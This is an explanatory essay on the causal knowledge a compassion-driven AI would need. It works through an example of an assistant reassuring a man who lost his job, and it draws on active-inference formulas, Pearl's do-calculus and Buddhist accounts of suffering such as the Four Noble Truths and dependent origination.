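# What an AI driven by compassion would need to know about the causes of suffering

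## Why does a compassionate AI need to know what causes suffering?

Compassion is the wish that others be free of suffering, together with readiness to act on it. Buddhist writers, who call it *karuṇā*, have written for more than two thousand years about how to cultivate it. More recently, some researchers have proposed compassion as a foundation for artificial intelligence (AI). They work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and interests. Common alignment methods mostly set limits. Developers write rules, train a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor what it does. Advocates of compassionate AI hope that a system whose basic drive was to relieve suffering would also behave well in situations that developers had not foreseen.

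The Buddhist term *dukkha* covers suffering in a broad sense, from physical pain to the unsatisfactoriness of whatever does not last. *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being* (Graves and Compson, 2024), which is mainly concerned with healthcare, defines suffering more narrowly as the unpleasant or anguishing experience of losing, or being about to lose, some bodily, material, social or spiritual aspect of oneself. It describes human compassion as an emotional response to such suffering that moves a person to relieve it. Whether a machine could have that emotion is a separate question, because the emotion alone does not relieve suffering.

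Relieving suffering takes both compassion and knowledge of what is causing the suffering and how a given action would affect it. For centuries, physicians bled patients who had fevers. Many no doubt meant well, but the bleeding weakened their patients. Graves and Compson cite earlier work on medical care for the claim that a compassionate AI must likewise evaluate the effects of its actions.

Suppose a man who has lost his job asks an AI assistant every night whether he was to blame. The assistant tells him he was not, and he calms down, but an hour later the worry is back. The assistant is as compassionate as anyone could want. It notices his distress, gives it great weight and responds at once. Yet the same wish to help could lead to either of two results. The reassurance may get him through the worst hour of a hard month, or each answer may teach him that the question needs an answer,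 so that he asks more often.

### Proposals to make care the drive

The best-known advocate of a caring AI is probably Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, he told a conference in Toronto that developers should give AI "maternal instincts", so that a system far more intelligent than people would still put them first. He made a similar appeal in October 2026, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) adds that researchers have no reliable method for ensuring this. Hinton's proposal concerns the AI's motive, but a mother also learns, over months, which cry means hunger and which means a fever. An AI with her devotion and none of that knowledge could give the wrong care.

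OpenAI now also names care among its aims. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the company's public guidelines for model behaviour around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following the relevant norms and doing work people can rely on. Another value, minimising harm, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, but a model can account only for the consequences it is able to foresee.

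Some evidence suggests that training can give an AI the wish to relieve suffering. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trained language models to associate the idea of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant with compassion towards animals. The compassion carried over to humans and to unfamiliar kinds of beings, though neither had appeared in the training data. However, the paper measured this partly with a benchmark of moral reasoning, and a model can show concern when it reasons about a creature's suffering and still be wrong about what would end it.

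In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) define care in terms meant to fit any system with goals, from a bacterium to a robot. They define stress as the gap between a system's current state and its optimal one, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the degree to which a system can identify and seek that relief. They suggest that "stress" is also a good translation of *duḥkha*, the Sanskrit form of *dukkha*. They then compare agents by the largest goals each can pursue in space and time. A bacterium manages the sugar around it, a dog probably cannot care about something a hundred miles away and two months in the future, and people work towards ends they will not live to see. In their account, compassion arises when the sensors an agent uses to monitor its own state start to register the states of others.

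The bodhisattva, the Buddhist figure who vows to reach awakening for the sake of all sentient beings, is the extreme case of this widening care. Doctor and colleagues draw the bodhisattva's sphere of care as infinite. Inside it they draw the much smaller region of states that a human being who has just taken the vow can physically reach, and they grant that such a person would hardly notice a difference after the ceremony. The tradition accordingly gives the bodhisattva two drives, affectionate care for beings and insight into how things are, and the vow includes a promise to acquire knowledge of everything. Caring about more gives an agent a reason to learn more but does not supply the knowledge, a distinction that Doctor and colleagues' slogan, "intelligence as care", tends to blur.

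The size of a gap also doesn't show what caused it. Doctor and colleagues compare stress to the loss function in machine learning, which measures how far a model's output is from the desired one. Engineers can reduce a loss because the training procedure calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal weights would alter it. Nobody can do the same calculation for a human life. The man is plainly miserable at eleven at night, but his misery doesn't show what would relieve it. Even his optimal state is unclear. It could be a new job, or an end to the question whether or not he finds one.

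Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) build on this work in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*. They propose four Buddhist principles for AI: mindfulness, or continuously monitoring one's own processes; emptiness, the recognition that every goal and belief is provisional; non-duality, a loosening of the boundary between self and other; and "boundless care", which motivates reducing suffering everywhere. They warn that an agent can have wisdom without compassion, or the reverse. In "cold wisdom", it understands the teaching but fails to act on it. In "dumb compassion", it is eager to help but lacks insight into the fundamental causes of distress, or it becomes attached to being the helper. An assistant that reassures the same man every night and counts each calm hour as a success would fit the description of dumb compassion well.

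### A formula for care

The 2025 paper also puts boundless care into mathematics. The authors use active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent carries a probabilistic model of the world and both perceives and acts so as to keep down a quantity called free energy, roughly the mismatch between what the model predicts and what the agent meets. They write their formula as an integral, which is the same as this average:

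$$F_{\text{care}} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(s,w,u) - \ln p(o\mid s,w,\gamma_w) - \ln p(s,w\mid u) - \ln p(u)\big]$$

Applied to the man and his assistant, the symbols read as follows.

- $o$ is what the system observes, here the man's messages.
- $s$ stands for the system's own states.
- $w$ is the well-being of others. The assistant cannot see it and has to infer it from the messages.
- $u$ is a policy, meaning a course of action, such as reassuring him or asking about his day.
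- $q(s,w,u)$ is the system's working estimate of all these, as a probability distribution.
- $p(o\mid s,w,\gamma_w)$ gives the probability of the observations if the states and the well-being were such and such.
- $\gamma_w$ is a precision, a number for how much trust the system places in signs of others' distress.
- $p(s,w\mid u)$ gives the states and the well-being to expect under each policy.
- $p(u)$ is the system's leaning towards each policy before any evidence comes in.

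The sign $\mathbb{E}_q$ stands for the average over every combination of $s$, $w$ and $u$, weighted by the system's own estimate $q$. Grouping the terms splits the result in two:

$$F_{\text{care}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(o\mid s,w,\gamma_w)\big] + \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln\frac{q(s,w,u)}{p(s,w\mid u)\,p(u)}\right]$$

The left-hand part grows when the system's estimate explains the man's messages badly, and the right-hand part grows when the estimate differs from what the model predicted. The parameter $\gamma_w$ appears only on the left. If the errors follow a bell curve, it multiplies the squared difference between the distress signal the system receives and the one it predicted, so doubling $\gamma_w$ doubles the penalty for misreading him. Laukkonen and colleagues want a high value for $\gamma_w$, the parameter that makes others' distress count.

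The term $p(s,w\mid u)$ describes how the assistant's replies affect the man. The paper leaves it unspecified, which is reasonable for a formula offered as an illustration, but everything a helper needs to know about the causes of suffering has to go there. Suppose the term wrongly gives reassurance a high chance of leaving him well, because someone estimated it from how people feel ten minutes later. Raising $\gamma_w$ will make the assistant quicker to notice that he is miserable, but it will still rely on the same faulty estimate and reassure him again, more urgently.

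The formula as it stands also does not rank high well-being above low. Sullberg explains in *Engineering Compassion* that a system can close the gap between expectation and experience either by changing the world to fit its model or by changing its model to fit the world. An assistant that fully expected the man to be wretched would not be surprised when he was. The usual remedy in active inference is to build the preference into the model's prior expectations, so that the system "expects" people to be well and acts to make it so. But if a designer writes that preference into $p(s,w\mid u)$, the same term has to represent both what the system predicts and what it prefers, and the nightly reassurance already depends on a hopeful prediction of this kind.

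The 2025 paper proposes giving AI benevolent goals at many scales of time, so that a system can recognise when some suffering serves a longer-term end, as it does in raising a child. The paper's own trial was more modest. GPT-4o was prompted to reflect on the four principles, and its results improved on AILuminate, a benchmark of resistance to prompts meant to draw out dangerous behaviour. A model can pass such a test without knowing how its comfort will affect a person a week later.

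### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

To fill the blank term, a system needs a causal model, which represents what causes what and lets the system work out the effects of an action. It may not be able to learn one from records alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a hundred nights the assistant reassures the man on fifty and talks with him about other things on the other fifty. Each time, he mentions how he slept. He is applying for jobs, and a rejection letter comes on half the days. After a letter he pleads harder, so the assistant reassures him more often.

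| | Reassured | Slept well | Not reassured | Slept well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a rejection letter | 40 nights | 8 | 10 nights | 2 |
| Other days | 10 nights | 8 | 40 nights | 32 |
| All days | 50 nights | 16 (32%) | 50 nights | 34 (68%) |

The rows show that, whatever the assistant does, he sleeps well one night in five after a letter and four nights in five on other days. The letter is a *confounder*, a common cause of two things that makes one look like the cause of the other. Someone who looks only at the totals is *observing*, and would wrongly conclude that reassurance ruins his sleep.

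*Intervening* means changing one thing from outside, as when the assistant settles in advance, regardless of the day's post, that it will reassure him. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as $do(u)$. If the letter $d$ is the only confounder, the effect follows from the table by averaging over the two kinds of day:

$$P(w\mid do(u)) = \sum_d P(w\mid u,d)\,P(d)$$

With reassurance, that comes to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 50 per cent, and without reassurance it is also 50 per cent, so in this invented case reassurance makes no difference to his sleep. But the assistant can do this calculation only if it knows about the letters, and he may never have mentioned them.

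A *causal graph* records such assumptions as a drawing, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Here arrows run from the letter to his pleading, from the pleading to the reassurance, and from the letter to his sleep. A helper ought to worry about another possible arrow, from tonight's reassurance to tomorrow night's question. A table of how he slept the same night could not show that effect.

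A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Last Tuesday the assistant reassured the man, and he lay awake. Would he have slept if it had asked about his brother instead? Even a perfect experiment over many nights would give only averages, which can't establish what would have happened on that particular night. When the man asks whether he was to blame, he is partly asking a counterfactual question too: whether he would still have the job if he had acted differently.

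For a helper, the upright bar in $p(s,w\mid u)$ has to mean "if the system does $u$". If the system estimates this term from old conversations, the bar instead means "in the conversations where $u$ occurred", which is why the totals in the table are misleading. The system could learn the effects properly by varying its replies at random, but that would mean experimenting on people in distress.

### What the assistant would have to know

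The assistant needs all this knowledge even though the man has told it he wants reassurance, because people's preferences often diverge from their well-being. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Positive Alignment*, noting that people may prefer flattery to truth or a quick answer to real understanding. They use "positive alignment" to mean developing AI that stays safe and cooperative and also actively supports human and ecological flourishing, on terms that users and communities set for themselves. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) distinguishes "catering", which serves immediate wants, from caring, which sometimes means going against what a person wants at the moment for the sake of how his life goes.

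The obvious danger is an assistant that overrules people for their own good. Laukkonen and colleagues treat paternalism as a serious risk in their 2026 paper and want users to authorise any guidance they get. OpenAI's new Model Spec takes a similar line in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under the Spec, a model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think longer, and may raise them with him. It should not treat its guess about what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. This seems right, and it makes causal knowledge more necessary, because an assistant that tells the man "these answers may be keeping the question alive" needs grounds for saying so.

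To help him, then, it would have to know at least the following.

- What he is asking for. "Was I to blame?" can be a request for a fact, for comfort, or for permission to stop thinking about it.
- Why he lost the job. If his employer closed the whole site, the assistant can truthfully tell him that nothing he did would have saved his post. If he missed deadlines for a year, the nightly "no" is false, and he may half know it, which could be why it wears off.
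- What brings the question back each night. It may be the urge to be rid of a feeling, a form of the craving that Buddhist teaching names as the origin of suffering. It may be the rent.
- What each possible reply does by the next morning and by the next month, compared with what would have happened without it. On a common though disputed definition, that comparison decides whether the assistant has harmed him. Laukkonen and colleagues ask whether an AI acts as a scaffold for growth or a crutch that creates dependency, and only studies that follow people over time can tell.
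- Whom else the replies reach. A man who takes his worry to a machine at eleven may be sparing his wife, or he may have stopped talking to her.
- What he would choose if he saw the pattern himself. The assistant can describe it to him and ask.
- How far to trust its own picture. It has one man's messages from the worst hour of his day. If they hint at suicide, a wrong guess costs far more than a bad night's sleep, and the assistant has to recognise when he needs someone who can sit in the room with him.

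## How do the Four Noble Truths diagnose suffering?

Buddhism's general answer to why the man's worry returns each night is a set of four short claims, the Four Noble Truths. According to tradition, the Buddha first taught them in a deer park near Benares, to five ascetics who had been his companions before his awakening. *A Secular Buddhism* (Batchelor, 2012) counts seventeen surviving versions of this first sermon in Pāli, Sanskrit, Chinese and Tibetan. Stated as causal claims, the truths are as follows.

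- **The condition.** Life as people ordinarily live it involves *dukkha*.
- **Its origin.** Dukkha arises from craving (*taṇhā*), the urge to get, keep or be rid of an experience.
- **Its cessation.** When craving ceases completely, dukkha ceases too.
- **The path.** Craving ceases through the practice of the noble eightfold path: right view, intention, speech, action, livelihood, effort, mindfulness and concentration.

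The third truth, that dukkha ends when craving ends, is a stronger claim than the second, that craving is the origin of dukkha. If people who crave more also suffer more, a confounder such as poverty could explain both. The third truth goes beyond such a correlation by predicting that removing craving would end all dukkha. This implies that craving is a necessary condition of every kind of dukkha.

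Anālayo (2011), in *Right View and the Scheme of the Four Truths in Early Buddhism*, translates a discourse that lists several kinds of suffering (dukkha): birth, old age, disease, death, separation from what one likes, association with what one dislikes, and not getting what one wishes for. The Pāli wording that Gethin quotes in *Foundations of Buddhism* adds sorrow, grief, pain, unhappiness and unease. The list ends with the summary that the five "aggregates" affected by clinging are dukkha. These are the body, feeling, perception, mental formations such as intentions, and consciousness, which together make up a person's experience.

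"Suffering" is a poor translation of *dukkha* when it describes the five aggregates of clinging, as Anālayo argues in *The Chinese Parallels to the Dhammacakkappavattana-sutta*. Anyone who looks inward can confirm that people enjoy their bodies and feelings some of the time. He prefers "unsatisfactory", because none of the five aggregates can give lasting satisfaction.

### The headman's test

In the discourse *To Gandhabhaka*, the Buddha argues that craving causes suffering (dukkha). A village headman asks him how dukkha begins and ends. The Buddha replies that stories about the past or the future would only leave the headman doubtful, so he will argue from what the man can check for himself. He asks whether there are people in the town whose murder, imprisonment or fining would grieve the headman. The headman says that some people's misfortunes would grieve him and others' would not, because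 he feels desire and passion only for the first group. The Buddha then asks about the mother of the headman's son. In the translation in *The Second Noble Truth*, the headman answers that if anything happened to her, "My very life would be altered." The Buddha concludes that all dukkha is rooted in desire.

This is a sensible way to look for a cause, because the misfortune stays the same while the headman's grief varies with his attachment. But other things vary too. The people he loves may be the people he lives with or depends on, so their imprisonment could deprive him of money and company as well as breaking an attachment. The example also concerns only grief over other people. It gives little reason to think that attachment causes everything on the list, since a headman with no attachments could still get toothache.

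### Disease, pathogen, health, cure

Anālayo compares the truths to a medical diagnosis. The table below shows this comparison alongside the general pattern he finds in the truths and the practitioner's task for each one.

| Truth | Medical counterpart | General pattern | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dukkha | Disease | The thing in question | Understand it |
| Craving | Pathogen | Its cause | Abandon it |
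| Nirvana, the cessation of dukkha | Health | Its opposite | Realise it |
| Eightfold path | Cure | The cause of the opposite | Develop it |

The four-part pattern applies to more than dukkha. In the discourse that Anālayo translates, the monk Mahākoṭṭhita asks Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's leading disciples, what a person must understand to have right view. After each answer he asks whether there is another way. Sāriputta takes him through the things that nourish life, then dukkha, then every link of dependent origination, the chain of conditions that leads from ignorance to old age and death. For each, he says a person must understand the thing itself, its arising, its cessation and the path to its cessation.

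In this series, craving also has a cause, which is feeling, so whether craving counts as the cause of suffering depends on the question being asked. A helper who finds craving behind someone's distress can also ask what causes the craving, and may find something easier to change.

### The physician's four skills

One discourse, the *Discourse on the Physician*, is devoted to the medical comparison. It survives in the *Saṃyukta-āgama*, a collection of the Buddha's discourses in Chinese translation, but has no counterpart in the Pāli Canon, the scriptures of the Theravāda school. The Buddha tells his monks that a physician fit for a king has four skills: he understands the disease, its source, its cure, and when it is cured and will not come back. The Buddha then compares these skills to his own knowledge of the four truths. He adds that ordinary doctors do not know the fundamental cure for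 birth, old age, disease and death.

Understanding the disease includes telling apart complaints that look alike. *The Sacred and the Secular in a Medieval Chinese Buddhist Scripture* includes Salguero's translation of another version of the discourse, in which the doctor first understands the symptoms and so knows which medicine will work. A man who asks every night whether he was to blame could be grieving, depressed or frightened about money, and he might use the same words in each case.

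The doctor looks for the source by working out whether the illness came from wind, mucus, a chill, the season or some present event. Modern medicine has dropped most of these categories, but the same symptom can still have several causes that need different treatments. If the man's question comes back because he is behind on his rent, help with a benefits claim may do more for him than any answer about blame.

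The cures in the discourse include medication, vomiting, laxatives, nasal treatments, fumigation and sweating. In Salguero's version, the doctor chooses the part of the body through which to purge the disease. A helper likewise needs a range of treatments and some knowledge of what each one does. An assistant that can only talk has few treatments to offer, so it needs to recognise when the man should see a debt adviser or a doctor.

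A doctor may be able to diagnose an illness and prescribe a treatment in one visit, but must follow the patient to learn whether the illness returns. The assistant would likewise need to track how often the man asks his question over many weeks, including after the assistant changes its approach.

Even a lasting recovery would not prove that the treatment worked. Many fevers end on their own, which probably helped bloodletting keep its reputation. Similarly, the man may stop asking because he has found a job. In Salguero's version, the doctor can prevent a relapse because he understands the conditions that produced the disease. A helper therefore needs both a record of outcomes and an account of the cause. Three quiet nights mean little if the man is kept awake by rent he still cannot pay.

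A treatise that Anālayo cites in a note compares a *śrāvaka*, a disciple of the Buddha, to a physician who has only the four skills, and a bodhisattva to a physician who also knows every type of disease and medicine. People who seek only their own release need to understand only their own suffering, but a bodhisattva wants to help everyone and will meet troubles that he has never had himself.

### Did the scheme come from Indian medicine?

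Many scholars have held that the Buddha took his four-part scheme from the doctors of his day. Wezler (1984), in *On the Quadruple Division of the Yogaśāstra*, traced the idea to a footnote that Hendrik Kern published in 1882. Kern had relied on a yoga commentary written long after the Buddha's time, and later scholars repeated his claim without giving reasons. Wezler looked for older evidence and found none. The earliest surviving works of Āyurveda, India's classical medicine, are later than the Buddha. One of them, the *Carakasaṃhitā*, mentions the four kinds of medical knowledge in a single verse and gives them little importance.

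That verse and the *Discourse on the Physician* nevertheless both describe a doctor worthy of a king, and both put the cure before the lasting absence of disease. The Four Noble Truths have the reverse order, with cessation third and the path that brings it about fourth. Wezler inferred that the discourse took its list of skills from a medical source and kept the order. He saw no evidence that medicine had inspired the truths themselves. At the end of his article he went further and proposed that the Buddha had discovered the fourfold division and that medicine had borrowed it from Buddhism. He therefore gave up his earlier assumption that doctors had thought of it first.

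Anālayo gives the missing evidence less weight because no medical texts survive from the right period. He thinks the discourse reads as if its audience already knew how a doctor proceeds, and that the scheme could have been an everyday routine before anyone wrote it into a treatise. He thinks the mismatch in order supports this. On his account, Buddhists took over an existing medical list and rearranged it, perhaps to put each condition next to its cause. But Kenneth Zysk, whom he quotes, concluded from the same mismatch that the Buddha's original teaching cannot have contained a medical analogy.

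Divino (2025), in *The Dawn of the Physician*, finds the first record of India's theory of three bodily humours (bile, phlegm and wind) in the Pāli Canon, and thinks Buddhists probably inherited it from an older source shared with Āyurveda. This independent evidence makes systematic medicine in the Buddha's world more plausible, but it doesn't show that doctors used the scheme of the Four Noble Truths.

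Halbfass (1991) raises a different objection in *The Therapeutic Paradigm and the Search for Identity in Indian Philosophy*. As Anālayo quotes him, he found it hard to see why early Buddhists would have treated the truths as an overwhelming discovery if they had borrowed them from doctors. Anālayo answers that the discovery was the experience of nirvana, and that the four truths described it in a way other people could follow. This seems a fair answer, though it doesn't establish that any borrowing took place. The present evidence doesn't show whether Buddhists or doctors had the scheme first.

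The answer would not settle whether the diagnosis is right. A doctor could use the same four headings to blame an illness on excess bile and prescribe a purge, and be wrong. Wezler also observes that a patient who recovers gets back the health he had before, whereas Buddhism recognises no earlier state free from dukkha. This matters to a helper because a doctor can compare a patient with how he was last year, but someone following the Buddha's cure has no such baseline.

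### Can craving explain illness, ageing and injury?

The first truth's list of dukkha includes disease, old age and death. *Suffering's mental causes are not merely conventional* (Indian Philosophy Blog, 2021) points out that the second truth mentions no origin other than craving. Taken at face value, the two truths together make craving the cause of malaria, which a person can catch without wanting anything. The claim is much easier to accept for two other items on the list, separation from what one likes and not getting what one wishes for. These already contain a liking or a wish, so it is almost true by definition that wanting plays a part in them.

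In the discourse *To Sivaka*, the Buddha himself rejects a single-cause theory of pain. A wanderer named Sīvaka asks him about teachers who believe that everything a person feels comes entirely from past actions. The Buddha replies that they are wrong, and lists eight causes of feeling:

- bile
- phlegm
- wind
- a combination of these humours
- the change of the seasons
- uneven care of the body
- harsh treatment, or "injuries" in the translation on Access to Insight
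- the results of *kamma*, a person's past deeds

The causes the Buddha lists for Sīvaka do not include craving. He says that Sīvaka can know these causes for himself and that the world agrees about them.

Translators disagree about how much this limits the role of past kamma. According to a note in dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, the Buddha denies only that past kamma is the sole and sufficient cause of present feeling, and kamma may still cause the illnesses that lead to pain. The note to *To Sivaka* says that many of the bodily causes are themselves results of past actions. But it also says that medicine can cure a disease of the bile, so on either reading a sick person has reason to see a doctor.

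The Buddha's two tests, personal experience and common agreement, are less reliable than they sound. They led people to believe in the humours, and a European physician could have used them to defend bloodletting. The discourse gives good reason to look for several causes of pain, but a helper needs better methods to identify them.

The traditional defence of the second truth relies on rebirth. *The origin and cessation of suffering* explains that craving grows into clinging, clinging leads to actions that bring about a new life, and whoever is born will age and die. On this view, craving causes malaria because it leads to birth, and only someone who has been born can catch the disease. But everyone alive has been born, so birth cannot explain why one villager has malaria and her neighbour does not. Another problem is that, as Batchelor argues, nobody can convincingly demonstrate or refute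 rebirth. He adds that, on the traditional reading, people who still have a body can only reduce their suffering, because it ends fully only when rebirth does.

A narrower defence of this diagnosis does not rely on past lives. On this view, illness causes pain, and craving explains the distress that people add to it. Buddhist texts compare this added distress to a second arrow. The note to *To Sivaka* similarly says that medicine can correct the bile, while giving up attachment can end the mental suffering that physical pain brings. The Secular Buddhist Association's *On Craving* holds that people cannot wholly escape ageing, illness and death but can escape their aversion to them.

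Batchelor describes a student he calls Jane, who had painful scars from severe burns. A London pain clinic offered her steroid injections or an eight-week mindfulness course, and she chose the course. The pain remained, but it distressed her far less and she could lead a more active life. Her story cannot show that the course was responsible, but it illustrates how distress can fall while pain persists.

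Batchelor would drop the claim that craving causes dukkha. He suggests that craving arises from dukkha, and in *Secular Dharma* he treats it mainly as an obstacle to the path. He would replace the four truths with four tasks, so that a sick person need not believe that craving caused the sickness. Anālayo replies that the early texts clearly trace dukkha to craving and craving to ignorance. He points to the *arahant*, a fully awakened person, whose body and consciousness are still dukkha but no longer give rise to craving.

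Anālayo's reading of the texts looks stronger. But his example also counts against the broadest version of the second truth. If an arahant's body is still dukkha after craving has gone, then removing craving does not remove all dukkha, at least during this life. It could still remove the distress, so the narrower defence is the one a helper can use.

Divino finds a similar division of labour in the Pāli Canon. Physicians treat *roga*, illness of the body or mind, and ascetics treat dukkha. The texts rank the ascetic's cure higher because liberation also ends the conditions in which illness arises, but they do not reject medicine, and the Buddha himself had a physician, Jīvaka. Likewise, the man who lost his job may need both rent money and help with the urge to work out, every night, whether he was to blame.

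## How does dependent origination say suffering arises?

If craving brings the man's question back every night, something must also bring about the craving. Buddhists trace such conditions through the doctrine of dependent origination (*paṭicca-samuppāda*), which holds that things, suffering included, arise from conditions and cease when those conditions cease. The general formula has four lines:

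1. When this is, that is.
2. When this arises, that arises.
3. When this is not, that is not.
4. When this ceases, that ceases.

"This" and "that" in the formula can stand for different conditions and results. The most common list has twelve links, each a condition for the next, but the early discourses also contain shorter lists. In *Dependent Arising*, Anālayo (2020) points out that birth and death alone are already an instance of dependent origination, and that the twelve links are one application of the principle among several.

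### The twelve links

In the discourse *An Analysis of Dependent Co-arising*, the Buddha names the links in order and then defines each of them.

| Link | Pāli | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ignorance | *avijjā* | Not knowing the Four Noble Truths |
| 2. Formations | *saṅkhārā* | Willed acts of body, speech and mind |
| 3. Consciousness | *viññāṇa* | Awareness of something through one of the senses or the mind |
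| 4. Name-and-form | *nāmarūpa* | Mental activity (feeling, perception, intention, contact, attention) together with the physical body |
| 5. Six senses | *saḷāyatana* | The usual five, plus the mind, which has thoughts and memories as its objects |
| 6. Contact | *phassa* | The meeting of a sense, its object and consciousness |
| 7. Feeling | *vedanā* | The pleasant, unpleasant or neutral tone of an experience, which is simpler than an emotion such as grief |
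| 8. Craving | *taṇhā* | The urge to get, keep or be rid of an experience |
| 9. Clinging | *upādāna* | Holding on to pleasures, opinions, rules and vows, or ideas about oneself |
| 10. Becoming | *bhava* | Existence in the world of the senses or in one of two subtler kinds of world |
| 11. Birth | *jāti* | The appearance of a new being with a body and senses |
| 12. Ageing and death | *jarāmaraṇa* | Broken teeth, grey hair, failing faculties and the end of life, with grief, pain and despair |

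The Pāli word for clinging also means fuel. In *The Analysis of Conditional Origination*, Ānandajoti prefers "continuation" to "becoming" as a translation of the tenth link, which makes it easier to see how clinging could feed it. The Buddha then goes through the list again to describe cessation. When ignorance fades away completely, formations cease, and so does each later link, down to grief and despair.

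The first four links are the hardest to recognise in ordinary life. Anālayo draws on research by Joanna Jurewicz, who found a similar sequence in a Vedic creation myth: a state without cognition, a first impulse, consciousness, and then name and form. He suggests that the Buddha took a story his listeners knew and changed the ending so that it led to the creation of suffering. If so, he may have shaped the opening links partly for that audience, and a modern helper does not need to match each one to a psychological stage.

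### One evening, from contact to clinging

The middle of the list is easier to apply to the man who lost his job. At eleven at night he remembers the meeting in which his manager dismissed him. The mind counts as a sense and the memory as its object, so this is contact. The memory is unpleasant, which is feeling. He wants the unpleasantness to stop, which is craving. Then he fixes on the opinion that he cannot rest until he knows whether he was to blame, and perhaps on an idea of himself as someone who lets people down. This is clinging, and it leads him to turn to the assistant.

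The assistant tells him he was not to blame. Its message is a new contact, and his relief is a pleasant feeling. Pleasant feelings can lead to craving as easily as unpleasant ones, so he may want the relief back when it wears off.

But the relief may also let him fall asleep, and then nothing more happens that night. Which outcome to expect depends on whether feeling must lead to craving or only can.

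### What kind of claim does each link make?

An effect cannot occur without a necessary condition, and it always occurs when a sufficient condition is present. In *Dependent Origination*, the monk Ajahn Brahm (2002) illustrates the difference with fire. Fuel is necessary for fire but not sufficient, since some fuel stays unlit. Fire always produces heat, so it is sufficient for heat, though heat has other sources.

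Brahm takes the first half of the formula to express sufficiency and the second half to express necessity. Writing $A$ for "this" and $B$ for "that", his reading is:

$$\text{lines 1 and 2: } A \Rightarrow B \qquad\qquad \text{lines 3 and 4: } \neg A \Rightarrow \neg B$$

By his own account, however, in three of the eleven steps the earlier link is not enough to produce the next. Formations need not lead to a new consciousness, and clinging need not lead to becoming, because a person may reach full awakening before death and so escape the rebirth that earlier acts would have brought. Feeling need not lead to craving either, since awakened people have feelings but never crave, and ordinary people do not crave after every feeling.

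The monk Sunyo, in *IF or ONLY IF*, thinks the problem is how the first line is translated. He uses "only if" in his translation: only if there is this will there be that. In steps that Brahm accepts, he finds cases where the condition is present but the result doesn't follow. For example, people who die young were born but never grew old, and a healthy eye sees nothing when there is nothing in view.

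He also examines how the Buddha reasons backwards from old age and death to birth. This inference is valid if there is old age and death only if there is birth. It doesn't follow from "if there is birth, there is old age and death", just as knowing that Saturday is on the weekend doesn't let you conclude that a weekend day is Saturday, since it might be Sunday.

Sunyo's reading makes the first and third lines logically equivalent. That seems a minor drawback, since teachers who pass on texts by memory often state a point both positively and negatively, and his reading fits the links better. *The meaning of paccaya in Dependent Origination*, an online discussion, summarizes a compromise by the monk Brahmali. He assumes that ignorance is present in the background throughout, so feeling is generally enough to produce craving, though not always.

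The Buddha's own test of the links also concerns necessity. In *The Great Causes Discourse*, he asks his attendant Ānanda to imagine that no being of any kind were ever born anywhere. Would there be ageing and death? Ānanda says there would not. The Buddha repeats the question for becoming, clinging, craving and the rest, each time removing the condition completely and asking whether the effect would remain. This is a counterfactual question about an imagined intervention. In Pearl's notation, necessity and sufficiency become:

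$$P(B \mid do(\text{no } A)) = 0 \qquad\qquad P(B \mid do(A)) = 1$$

The $do$ matters because logical conditions have no causal direction. Sunyo notes that rain is a sufficient condition for clouds, since it never rains without them. But a plane that sprayed water over a field would not make a cloud.

Ānanda's answers are convincing partly because the questions are easy. It is hard to imagine clinging in someone who has never wanted anything. The test also removes each condition entirely, but a helper usually needs to know what would happen if there were somewhat less of it. We can't tell from the formula whether the man would sleep better if his craving for an answer fell by half.

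### Drawing the chain as a causal graph

*Ignorance, epistemology and soteriology* (Eltschinger, 2010) reports that Indian Buddhist scholars held that feeling produces craving only when ignorance accompanies it. This would explain why feeling leads to craving in one person and not in another. A causal graph of the twelve links therefore needs an arrow from ignorance directly to craving, as well as the one from feeling. The obvious graph, a straight line from each link to the next, leaves out that direct arrow and so can't account for the difference between people.

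```
ignorance --> formations --> consciousness <--> name-and-form
    |                                                 |
    |                                                 v
    |            feeling <------ contact <------ six senses
    |               |
    |               v
    +----------> craving --> clinging --> becoming --> birth

|

v

ageing, death, grief, despair
```

The second arrow also explains how awakening can end craving during a person's life. If ignorance led to craving only along the straight line, ending ignorance would end craving only by first ending consciousness, the senses and feeling, all of which an awakened person still has.

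The double-headed arrow marks a loop. When the Buddha traces the conditions backwards in *The Great Causes Discourse*, he reaches consciousness and name-and-form and finds that each depends on the other. A body in the womb would not develop without consciousness, and consciousness needs a mind and body to become established in. In *Sheaves of Reeds*, a disciple compares the two to sheaves that stand by leaning against each other. Sunyo takes this to mean that each is necessary but not sufficient for the other. If each were sufficient, they would sustain each other forever and nobody could escape rebirth.

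Standard causal graphs do not allow loops, but a modeller can represent one by adding time steps, so that consciousness at one moment affects name-and-form at the next, which then affects later consciousness. This works for feedback such as the man's nightly questions, where tonight's answer may affect tomorrow's question, but less well for the reeds, because they hold each other up at the same moment.

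Ignorance is not a first cause either, although it heads the list. Buddhadhamma's *Dependent Origination* quotes the Buddha as teaching that ignorance arises with the "taints", deep-seated tendencies of the mind that include ignorance itself. Anālayo (2015) observes in *Saṁyukta-āgama Studies* that ignorance and the taints condition each other in the Pāli version of Sāriputta's discourse on right view. In the Chinese version, Sāriputta declines to go back further than ignorance and asks his questioner why he keeps pursuing the matter. A helper tracing the causes of suffering also has to stop somewhere, preferably at a condition that somebody can change.

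*The Great Causes Discourse* also has a branch, left out of the graph, that runs from craving through possessiveness to quarrels and violence.
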